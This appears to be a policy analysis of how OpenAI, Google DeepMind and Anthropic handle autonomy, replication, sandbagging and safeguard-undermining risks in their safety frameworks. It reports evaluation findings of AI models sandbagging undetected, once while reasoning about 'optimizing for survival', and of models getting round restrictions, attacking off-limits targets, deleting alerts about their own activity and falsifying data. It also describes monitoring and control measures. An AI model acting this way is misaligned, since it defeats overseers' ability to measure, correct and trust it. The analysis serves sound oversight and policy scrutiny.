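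GPT-5 was High in biology, so its card gives some evidence of how OpenAI reads the conditions in the Research Categories. The public summary of its safeguards report makes three claims: users can't get the model to cause severe harm, OpenAI would catch in time anyone who did get dangerous help, and access controls would protect the unrestricted version from theft. None covers a model that causes harm by itself. This omission fits the narrower reading, in which a High model needs a misalignment report only if it also has long-range autonomy, since METR found that GPT-5's autonomous abilities were far from dangerous. The omission would also fit if OpenAI treated the potential responses as optional.

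OpenAI repeated some of its deception tests on later models. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists them next to the tests for disallowed content, mainly as a check that the model hasn't become much worse. More models also met the condition of being treated as High. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for an Instant model.

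In September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, OpenAI published a much larger set of results for GPT-6 Astra. The formal capability assessment covers the three Tracked Categories. Results relevant to the Research Categories are in the chapters on alignment, cybersecurity and monitorability (how well monitors can detect bad behaviour).

| Research Category | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
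|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | METR: time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes | OpenAI: built a working browser attack in 29 hours without expert guidance. Irregular, a security company: solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once |
| Sandbagging | Apollo Research: covert or deceptive actions in about 4% of runs. METR: no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs | OpenAI: can sandbag on instruction in ways its monitors would probably not catch reliably |
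| Autonomous replication and adaptation | METR: unlikely to be capable of it | No replication test in the capability assessment |
| Undermining safeguards | METR: sabotage of AI development unlikely. Apollo Research: the same deception tests as above | OpenAI: better than its predecessor at respecting restrictions, but harder to monitor. UK AI Security Institute: no unprompted sabotage of safety research. Apollo Research: falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs |
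| Nuclear and radiological | Not part of the Research Category update | No test in the capability assessment |

The sandbagging results for Astra are the most serious in the table. OpenAI told the model to underperform and hide it, then checked whether its monitors noticed. It concluded that it would probably not catch Astra reliably if the model tried this on its own. OpenAI also mentioned Astra's ability to sandbag undetected in its shorter public safety overview. The test shows that Astra can sandbag, but OpenAI's definition of sandbagging also includes a "propensity", and nobody has shown that Astra does it without instructions.

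OpenAI could therefore say that Astra doesn't meet the definition and that the company has no need to adjust the test results. But if the monitors miss sandbagging, OpenAI will never have a reason to use a different testing method or a conservative upper bound. This is a good argument for using these measures by default on any model that can sandbag covertly, whatever its tendencies.

OpenAI's own tests for undermining safeguards were mostly encouraging. When a warning or access restriction blocked Astra, the model looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and left an off-limits target nearby. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

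The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar test and got a worse result. It put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked outside software projects that weren't part of the task. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute couldn't tell whether it would do the same in a real one. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the contrast shows why it matters that OpenAI didn't promise outside testing for this tier. In this case, OpenAI allowed the testing and published the unfavourable result.

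Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra rarely falsified data, but in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did, Astra's reasoning showed that it thought it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

OpenAI's browser test comes very close to meeting OpenAI's own definition of long-range autonomy. Astra received a goal, source code and standard research tools, and the supervising experts were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Breaking into one browser in a laboratory is not a complete cyberattack, which might also require fooling people. OpenAI used the result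 as evidence of cybersecurity capability and gave no separate verdict on long-range autonomy.

The capability assessment has no comparable evidence for autonomous replication, although OpenAI's sabotage tests included tasks that require similar skills, such as transferring protected weights and launching an unapproved version of a model. OpenAI may be doing work on nuclear and radiological threats that it can't publish because of classified information, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

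OpenAI also made a new promise in the Astra card, outside the Research Categories. It had found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because Astra reasoned more briefly and had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI decided to release the model anyway, mainly because Astra behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. It said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. This promise is closer to a threshold than anything in the research tier, but OpenAI didn't say in the card what the limit is or how it will measure it. It planned to share more about its approach in the following months.

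## How an unmeasured category can decide whether a binding duty applies

OpenAI's Research Categories create few duties of their own, but one of them, long-range autonomy, may determine whether a much stricter duty applies. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. These safeguards protect against a model causing harm by itself, without a malicious user. The wording is unclear about whether the duty covers every model that reaches the High threshold or only those that also have long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI has no threshold. This became a public dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding agent called GPT-5.3-Codex.

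### Two readings of one row

OpenAI sets out its strict duties in a table that lists each capability threshold with its associated risk and required safeguards. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. For such a model, OpenAI requires security controls, misuse safeguards "for external deployment", and misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", but it doesn't define "large-scale".

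The risk column describes two dangers. One is that attackers could launch many more attacks than they can now. The other is that a model that can get past OpenAI's sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, damage the company's ability to track every other risk.

On the broad reading, any model that is High in cybersecurity needs the misalignment safeguards, while on the narrow reading it needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy.

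The wording of the safeguards column favours the broad reading. OpenAI put other conditions in that column, such as "for external deployment", so it could have added one about autonomy. The framework also lists arguments that would satisfy the misalignment requirement, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. That argument would be an odd one to include if the requirement applied only to autonomous models. The point is slightly weaker because OpenAI wrote the list for all its Tracked Categories, but no other High threshold requires misalignment safeguards.

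The purpose of the row favours the narrow reading. OpenAI describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only risk in the row that calls for misalignment safeguards is the one involving long-range autonomy. OpenAI also chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways that harm could happen in a particular deployment. If a model can't act alone for long, OpenAI could reasonably rule out the long-range autonomy risk.

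Stein-Perlman noticed both readings when the framework came out in April 2025. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, and added in a footnote that the duty might also depend on long-range autonomy. He also said it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure its Research Categories.

| | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
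|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | The model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale | The same, and the model also has long-range autonomy |
| What evidence of low autonomy does | Helps OpenAI fulfil the duty, in a report that the Safety Advisory Group reviews | Means the duty never arises |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear | OpenAI still needs safeguards, or another good argument that the risk is low | OpenAI has to decide whether the duty applies |

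### How OpenAI applied the clause to GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it wasn't certain the model had reached the High threshold. It used three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on an emulated network. A High model would have to pass all three, but passing them didn't prove that a model was High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that it was High and applied the cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

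OpenAI added safeguards because it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, but it didn't do the same for long-range autonomy. It had no evidence yet that the model was capable of long-range autonomy, and concluded that the framework didn't require misalignment safeguards. It also admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this capability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes through a computer's command line. Without a threshold, no TerminalBench score would have counted as long-range autonomy.

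In a note in the same section, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous. It said it had intended the narrow reading and would make this more explicit in future versions.

The card contains a good deal of mixed evidence about the model's autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored security alerts, and deleted the alerts about its own activity. The model had been told to attack, so this isn't evidence that it would do this unprompted, but it is the kind of skill that the risk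 column describes.

In contrast, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular tested it on. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it.

OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy makes its conclusion harder to defend, because the definition's own example is a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI had just written that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyber operations from end to end. A model that could do that would have most of what the definition requires, though long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people when an attack depends on it. If OpenAI couldn't rule out end-to-end automation, it had little basis for confidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

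The broad reading wouldn't necessarily have stopped the launch, but it would have required OpenAI to write a safeguards report arguing that a misaligned model was unlikely to cause severe harm. The report couldn't have relied much on monitoring. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding agents for five months, but it reviewed activity only after the fact, and it wrote that this wouldn't be adequate for such a report.

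It could have argued that the model was well behaved. The monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, and Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception. But Apollo also found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, in some cases while reasoning about "optimizing for survival". The model scored 0.88 out of 1 in Apollo's sabotage tests, which told it to compromise another model, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.75. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do.

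OpenAI might still have used the same proxy tests to argue that the model lacked autonomy, because the framework does not specify how much assurance such arguments must provide. The broad reading would therefore probably have required only a written case, with its limitations listed, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. But OpenAI would have had to defend its view of the model's autonomy before using the model widely.

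### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which SB 53 had required it to follow since January. Nolan (2026) reported the group's three main arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. First, GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered the High threshold, but OpenAI didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. Second, OpenAI couldn't prove that the model lacked the relevant autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Third, if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

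OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The company was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

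Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity and thought OpenAI was trying to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. Stein-Perlman's footnote is good evidence against Calvin on the ambiguity, because it shows that a careful critic with no wish to help OpenAI had found the same passage unclear ten months earlier.

But the footnote also weakens OpenAI's case. The ambiguity had been public since the month the framework came out, and OpenAI resolved it in its own favour in the document that announced the first model it affected. The Midas Project's strongest argument is therefore that OpenAI should have clarified the clause beforehand. Its argument from benchmarks is weaker, because a model can outperform its rivals on autonomous tasks and still be unable to carry out a cyberattack alone.

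OpenAI also deserves some credit for publishing the facts that its critics used. Without the card, outsiders wouldn't have known that the company had no robust test for autonomy or that its monitoring fell short of the standard for a safeguards report.

### When judgement decides whether a duty exists

If OpenAI's narrow reading is correct, the clause works like this:

1. OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards only if a model that is High in cybersecurity also has long-range autonomy.
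2. OpenAI has no threshold for long-range autonomy and no robust test for it.
3. Unless a model actually carries out a cyberattack unaided, as OpenAI's models did against Hugging Face in July 2026, no result will clearly show that it has long-range autonomy.
4. OpenAI therefore decides whether the model has it, and in doing so decides whether the company has a duty at all.

The arrangement also gives OpenAI a reason to delay developing a good test for long-range autonomy. On the narrow reading, such a test could create a burdensome duty where the company is now free to decide. There is no evidence that OpenAI has delayed its research for this reason. It listed better measurement of autonomy among the work it was accelerating, though its promise to develop such tests has no deadline.

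One reply is that every framework depends on judgement. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is vague, since people can disagree about whether a target is "reasonably hardened", and the Safety Advisory Group also has to weigh mixed evidence for biological weapons. If needing judgement made a duty worthless, the duties in every framework would be worthless.

Judgement is unavoidable, but some judgements are much easier to check than others. Before it tested GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking ability, OpenAI had set thresholds that a model had to reach to be rated High. When the model reached them, OpenAI could still have argued that the tests were too easy, and its system card did list their weaknesses, but it would have had to explain publicly why a model that passed every test wasn't High. OpenAI had no such thresholds for autonomy, so it didn't have to give a similar explanation.

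Whether a duty applies also depends on the default when evidence is lacking. Anthropic's May 2025 rule counted a model as over the threshold unless the company could show that it fell well short. That rule also depends heavily on judgement, but under it a lack of evidence leads to more protection. The broad reading of OpenAI's clause would have had a similar effect. OpenAI already followed the same principle when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure that it was.

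A cautious default might lead a company to spend time and money on safeguards for models that plainly can't act alone. But it should be easy to show that those models lack autonomy, so the default would mostly affect models whose abilities are in doubt, which are the ones that need the safeguards.

### From High to Critical: GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI extended its safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to have them. By July, it was dealing with misbehaviour by a long-running model that its staff were using. OpenAI built a monitor that, unlike the monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex, could step in during a session by pausing it and alerting the user. It then replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all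 the ones they missed to be low-severity.

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. By the company's description, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence on Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

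On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke into a browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

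OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model at this level had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and that the safeguards against unauthorised actions had to apply during internal development as well as after release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported that the extra safety work had these two aims. OpenAI required a very high standard of alignment, with monitoring as a second layer that could quickly detect and contain harmful actions.

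The internal safeguards were much stronger than those for GPT-5.3-Codex:

- OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them.
- Every Astra model had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and staff could use it only in a limited way at first.
- Monitoring covered all work in which the model used tools, and alerted people who could stop it.
- OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet these rules until it did.

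OpenAI extended similar monitoring to outside customers. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to, so they would not fully protect against a failure of its alignment training.

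OpenAI's explanations of why these safeguards were mandatory differ slightly. On 1 September, it argued that a model with advanced cyber capabilities could cause harm by itself if misaligned, without mentioning long-range autonomy as a separate condition. In the system card two days later, OpenAI wrote that the framework required internal safeguards because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously". This wording fits the narrow reading, but OpenAI still had not published a threshold for that ability. It judged that the duty applied to Astra, having earlier judged that it did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

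The difference mattered little for Astra, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that address misalignment during the development of any Critical model. The Critical threshold also includes autonomy, through phrases such as "without human intervention", so a model that meets it has shown much of the ability that the narrow reading requires. OpenAI could fix the High row in a similar way by writing a measurable level of autonomy into its threshold, or it could require the safeguards whenever it can't rule autonomy out.

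OpenAI promised in February to clarify the clause, and it could do so in the rewrite it announced in August. That rewrite was still in preparation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Until a new version replaces the current one, the ambiguous row applies to a model that is High but not Critical.

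## New risks and demoted risks

OpenAI made long-range autonomy a Research Category in April 2025. Its first framework, published in December 2023, had loosely covered the subject under a category called model autonomy, where a high enough score would have blocked a release. The 2025 entry therefore replaced some duties as well as creating new ones. Whether a lower-tier entry tightens a framework depends on how the framework treated the risk before, which the entry alone doesn't show.

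Two companies could publish the same sentence, "we will study whether our models can copy themselves", when one had never mentioned the subject and the other had promised to stop developing any model that could copy itself. The first company would be promising slightly more than before, while the second would have replaced a strong rule with a weak one. A reader who compared only the current texts would think the two companies were equally careful.

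Before a risk enters a lower tier, the developer may have treated it in one of three ways:

- The developer had never named it. Any entry is then an addition, even if it only promises research.
- The developer had named it and attached duties to it, such as a threshold or a bar on release. If the new entry only promises research, it is a demotion.
- The developer had covered it in vaguer terms, usually inside a broader category. When the developer breaks up that category, some parts may keep strict duties while others lose them, which makes the change a split.

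### Model autonomy in OpenAI's 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four Tracked Risk Categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included both autonomous replication and AI research. OpenAI worried that people could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that adapts and resists shutdown. It also saw autonomy as a prerequisite for a model to steal its own weights, improve itself or gather resources.

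| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to | Nothing extra |
| Medium | Complete chains of actions and acquire resources, such as renting a server or finishing a freelance job, or do well-specified coding tasks | Nothing extra |
| High | "execute open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase", as a significant step towards self-improvement | Tighten security, and hold back release until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium |
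| Critical | "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", steal its own weights, or do AI research entirely by itself | Stop further development until safeguards brought the risk down to High |

OpenAI planned to score each model with and without its safeguards, so a High score without safeguards was not a permanent ban. OpenAI suggested that limiting a model to trusted users might be enough to lower the risk. The rule for Critical models had an exception for work that made them safer. For all four categories, it also required OpenAI to have "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

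OpenAI would also run evaluations for the category before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The team responsible would report monthly to the company's leadership and board, and outside auditors would check the scores. Autonomous replication had a threshold, tests and a severe consequence sixteen months before it became a Research Category.

The autonomy category was a weak safeguard against replication, which appeared only at the Critical level. A model that could rent servers and copy itself with a fair amount of human help could have scored Medium, which carried no restrictions, unless it was also good at machine learning (ML) engineering. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high, although he was very happy that the framework existed. OpenAI called its levels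 "speculative" and expected to refine them.

### How OpenAI divided the category in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI divided model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, which carry only research duties and "potential" responses. OpenAI argued that self-improvement needed different tests and posed a distinct risk, because it could rapidly accelerate AI capabilities in a way that would be hard to track and potentially impossible to reverse. It said the threat models for the other two were "not yet sufficiently mature" for a Tracked Category, but that they could qualify later.

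This was a clear demotion for autonomous replication. Under the 2023 text, if a model could survive and copy itself, OpenAI would have had to stop further development until it had adequate safeguards. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI might respond by making replication a Tracked Category again. The change also helps explain why OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra without a replication test in its capability assessment. Under the old rules, it would have had to score the model internally on a category that included replication, though it might have based most of that score on coding tests.

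A model stealing its own weights under current security used to be a Critical trigger, but it is no longer a separate threshold. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the cybersecurity category still covered it. That is plausible if the model steals its weights by hacking, since OpenAI mentions attacks on its own infrastructure as a Critical cyber risk, but less clear if the model already has legitimate access to the weights or persuades an employee to copy them.

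Long-range autonomy is harder to class as new or demoted. OpenAI described it as one aspect of the old category, but none of the 2023 autonomy levels was about carrying out a long, harmful plan. A model that could run a fraud scheme for weeks, but couldn't replicate or do advanced ML work, would probably have scored Medium. The 2025 entry names that risk directly but imposes weaker duties than the old rule, which covered the risk only indirectly.

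Self-improvement stayed in the strict tier, but some of its requirements became weaker. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a High model until safeguards had reduced its risk to Medium. For a model at the High level of self-improvement, the 2025 table lists only strong security to protect its weights. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would be willing to sell access to such a model as long as it had this protection. The 2025 framework generally requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is released, but it doesn't specify any release safeguards for self-improvement.

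OpenAI also loosened its Critical threshold for self-improvement. In 2023, fully autonomous AI research was enough to reach it, and OpenAI's example was a model that finds and validates a twofold gain in computing efficiency. The 2025 threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Mowshowitz thought this threshold was far too high, and that by the time OpenAI noticed several months of such progress, it would be too late to respond. Self-improvement stayed in the strict tier throughout, so comparing tiers alone would miss this change.

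### Nuclear weapons, persuasion and deception

OpenAI also demoted nuclear and radiological threats, moving them from the CBRN category to the Research Categories. Under the old category, it would have had to hold back a model that helped someone with basic training create such a threat. Besides the problem of classified information, OpenAI pointed out that anyone building a nuclear weapon would need fissile material and specialised equipment. Mowshowitz considered biological weapons by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats and said he could live with the change.

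OpenAI's reasons are sensible, but they don't rule out a threshold. Google DeepMind had moved in the opposite direction ten weeks earlier. Its first framework covered only biological weapons and listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for a later version. Version 2.0 set a threshold for all four, based on whether a model could significantly help an attacker with few resources cause mass casualties. With a general threshold like this, a developer doesn't have to work out every step of building a nuclear weapon, but the threshold may be harder to test.

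OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework entirely in 2025 because it decided the risk did not fit its criteria. Under the 2023 version, a model reached the High level if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and the Critical level if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI had used a High persuasion score as its worked example of a blocked release. It said it would now handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) noted the removal five months later, when it covered Google DeepMind's new work on harmful manipulation.

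Mowshowitz found only one criterion that would exclude persuasion, the requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He thought persuasion could meet that requirement, since a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it. He wanted OpenAI to make persuasion at least a Research Category.

OpenAI removed persuasion entirely, which suggests comparing a demotion with removal as well as with the previous text. Replication lost a great deal compared with the 2023 text, but unlike persuasion it kept a definition, a research programme and a route back to the strict tier. If OpenAI would otherwise have deleted replication, the Research Category preserved those things. The 2023 text is still the better baseline, because anyone can read it, while only OpenAI knows what it would otherwise have done.

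In 2023, OpenAI also included tests of deception under persuasion. Its sample tests would have checked whether a model could get employees to copy its weights or run code with a hidden backdoor. The framework still partly covers deception of the people overseeing a model, through the Research Category for undermining safeguards, but with weaker duties. It no longer covers persuasion of the public.

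Sandbagging is the only one of the five Research Categories that OpenAI's 2023 text didn't name. At most, it came under "unknown unknowns", a standing process for finding new risks and considering whether to track them. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped this process as an explicit part of the framework. A company with no open category for unexpected risks has to recognise and name each one before its framework can cover it.

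### Google DeepMind's Autonomy level

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a more direct threshold for replication than OpenAI's. Autonomy was one of its four risk domains and had a single Critical Capability Level. A model would reach that level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The company was mainly worried about misuse, since bad actors could use such a model for many kinds of harmful activity and expand without running short of computers.

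Google DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. If a model came close to a Critical Capability Level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause release or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

Google DeepMind had written out several levels of security and release safeguards but had not yet decided which ones Autonomy level 1 required. It aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, left out the Autonomy domain, so the level may have disappeared before the company had applied it to any model.

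Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that its new section on misalignment, which contained the exploratory levels for deceptive alignment, covered most of the advanced risk. Its threat models for misuse suggested that an autonomous model needed no additional safeguards on release. It thought about the second of the five security levels set out by RAND, a research organisation, would be enough to protect the model's weights.

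Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave almost opposite reasons. Google DeepMind believed it understood the misuse risk well enough to rule out extra safeguards on release, whereas OpenAI thought the threat models were too immature for the strict tier. If Google DeepMind's analysis is right, its reason is the stronger one, but outsiders cannot check the analysis because the footnote gives only the conclusion.

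The new section also doesn't fully replace the old level. Autonomy level 1 covered whether a model could get money and servers and run copies of itself, while the deceptive alignment levels cover whether it could understand its situation and get around oversight. A model that openly copied itself because a criminal told it to would have reached the old level but might not reach the new ones.

The Autonomy domain had not returned by April 2026. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version of the framework covers misuse in three areas (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation) and, separately, risks from ML research and misalignment.

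### Anthropic's replication threshold

Anthropic had the strictest rule on replication of the three companies. Under its first policy, from September 2023, a model belonged at ASL-3 if it could complete various steps towards replicating by itself. This would have required stronger safeguards well before a model could survive on its own.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the revised policy as "more flexible and nuanced" and says the company is keeping its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The revised policy made AI that automates AI research a full threshold, with required safeguards. At the checkpoint, Anthropic would test whether a model had reached that threshold and whether it posed any additional risks.

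Critics thought this had weakened the policy. One, in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that Anthropic had promised to look more closely when a model reached the checkpoint but not to take any particular action. The critic also thought the change was unexplained and asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risk. Another critic, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, found only a note in parentheses that replication might warrant attention, and nothing about models scheming or stealing their own weights.

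Whether this was a demotion depends partly on what the original threshold was. Anthropic later reported results against a "yellow line", a warning level before a real threshold. A model crossed the line if it succeeded on at least half of five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts was enough for a task to count. If the original threshold was only such a warning, a checkpoint would be nearly the same thing under another name.

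A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compared the documents and concluded that Anthropic had never said the original threshold was a yellow line. On that reading, replication skills went from being a reason for stronger safeguards in the first policy to a reason for more testing in the second. This counts as a demotion, even if Anthropic was right that its early tests were poor evidence of real danger.

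Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026, building version 3.0 around recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports with rules for outside review. The notes on the AI Safety Levels are in an appendix, and replication has no section of its own. Version 3.4 has the same outline. A Risk Report could discuss replication in more depth than any threshold did, but unlike the 2023 rule, it would not automatically require a safeguard.

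### Was autonomy advancing too fast to demote?

When METR compared the frameworks of these three companies, it listed autonomous replication and automated AI research among the dangers they covered. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies then demoted or dropped replication but kept strict thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

This agreement could mean that all three had learned that replication was less dangerous by itself than it first seemed. But their judgements were not independent. OpenAI wrote that its revision drew on "updated frameworks from industry peers", so it may have followed the others.

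Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's claim that the threat models for autonomy and replication were too immature. He wrote that autonomy was "emerging rapidly" and that both risks needed tracking at the top level. He also argued that a company cannot protect itself by preparing only for attacks it can describe in detail, because a capable autonomous model could cause harm in unforeseen ways.

His evidence was RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in the same month as OpenAI's revision. The institute divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a secure system, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. It wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five models on them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups.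 On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to 9.

The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would run reliably. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replication yet, but that they were improving quickly and might soon pose one.

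RepliBench supports Mowshowitz's view that the ability to self-replicate was approaching. It also shows that researchers could test for replication in a structured way, although a model that passes separate tasks may not be able to complete the whole process. It does much less to answer OpenAI's stated objection about the threat model, because a test can show that a model can copy itself without showing how the copies would cause severe harm. But OpenAI had put replication at its most severe level in 2023 because such a model would be very difficult to control, and in 2025 it did not say this had changed.

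Newer results on self-replication are mixed. In August 2025 METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to replicate on its own. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The tests used simplified environments, and the institute still thought replication was unlikely to succeed in the real world. These results are a stronger case for testing every new model for replication, which OpenAI's demotion made optional, than for halting development immediately.

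Later events support Mowshowitz more clearly on long-range autonomy. Fifteen months after OpenAI moved this risk to the Research Categories, the company's models broke into Hugging Face without a person directing the attack.

Only four of the ten entries in the table below are additions. The table lists the first time each company placed a risk in a lower tier, so it omits Google DeepMind's later level for stealth and situational awareness, which grew out of its work on deceptive alignment.

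| Entry | Where the risk stood before | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: autonomous replication, as part of a checkpoint | Early signs of it put a model at ASL-3 | Demotion |
| Anthropic, October 2024: cyber operations | No threshold of its own | Addition |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: deceptive alignment | Partly under Autonomy level 1, with misaligned AI on a list of possible additions | Split: the misuse side of Autonomy lost its threshold |
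| OpenAI, April 2025: long-range autonomy | Loosely covered by model autonomy | Split: self-improvement stayed in the strict tier |
| OpenAI, April 2025: autonomous replication and adaptation | A Critical trigger that could halt development | Demotion |
| OpenAI, April 2025: sandbagging | Not named | Addition |
| OpenAI, April 2025: undermining safeguards | Partly covered by deception tests under persuasion | Split: persuasion of the public left the framework |
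| OpenAI, April 2025: nuclear and radiological | Part of the CBRN category, with High and Critical levels | Demotion |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: harmful manipulation | Not named | Addition |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: CBRN attacks of significant but not severe harm | Below the existing CBRN threshold | Addition |

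## Early warning and the record of Google DeepMind's exploratory levels

Google DeepMind's lower tier for misalignment is the best place to check whether a lower tier can work as an early warning. The company has revised it twice since introducing it in February 2025, while Anthropic's list of capabilities to investigate has disappeared and OpenAI's Research Categories still have their original wording.

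A developer that means an entry as an early warning of stricter duties should:

- build tests for the risk, since without them it can't tell when stricter rules are due
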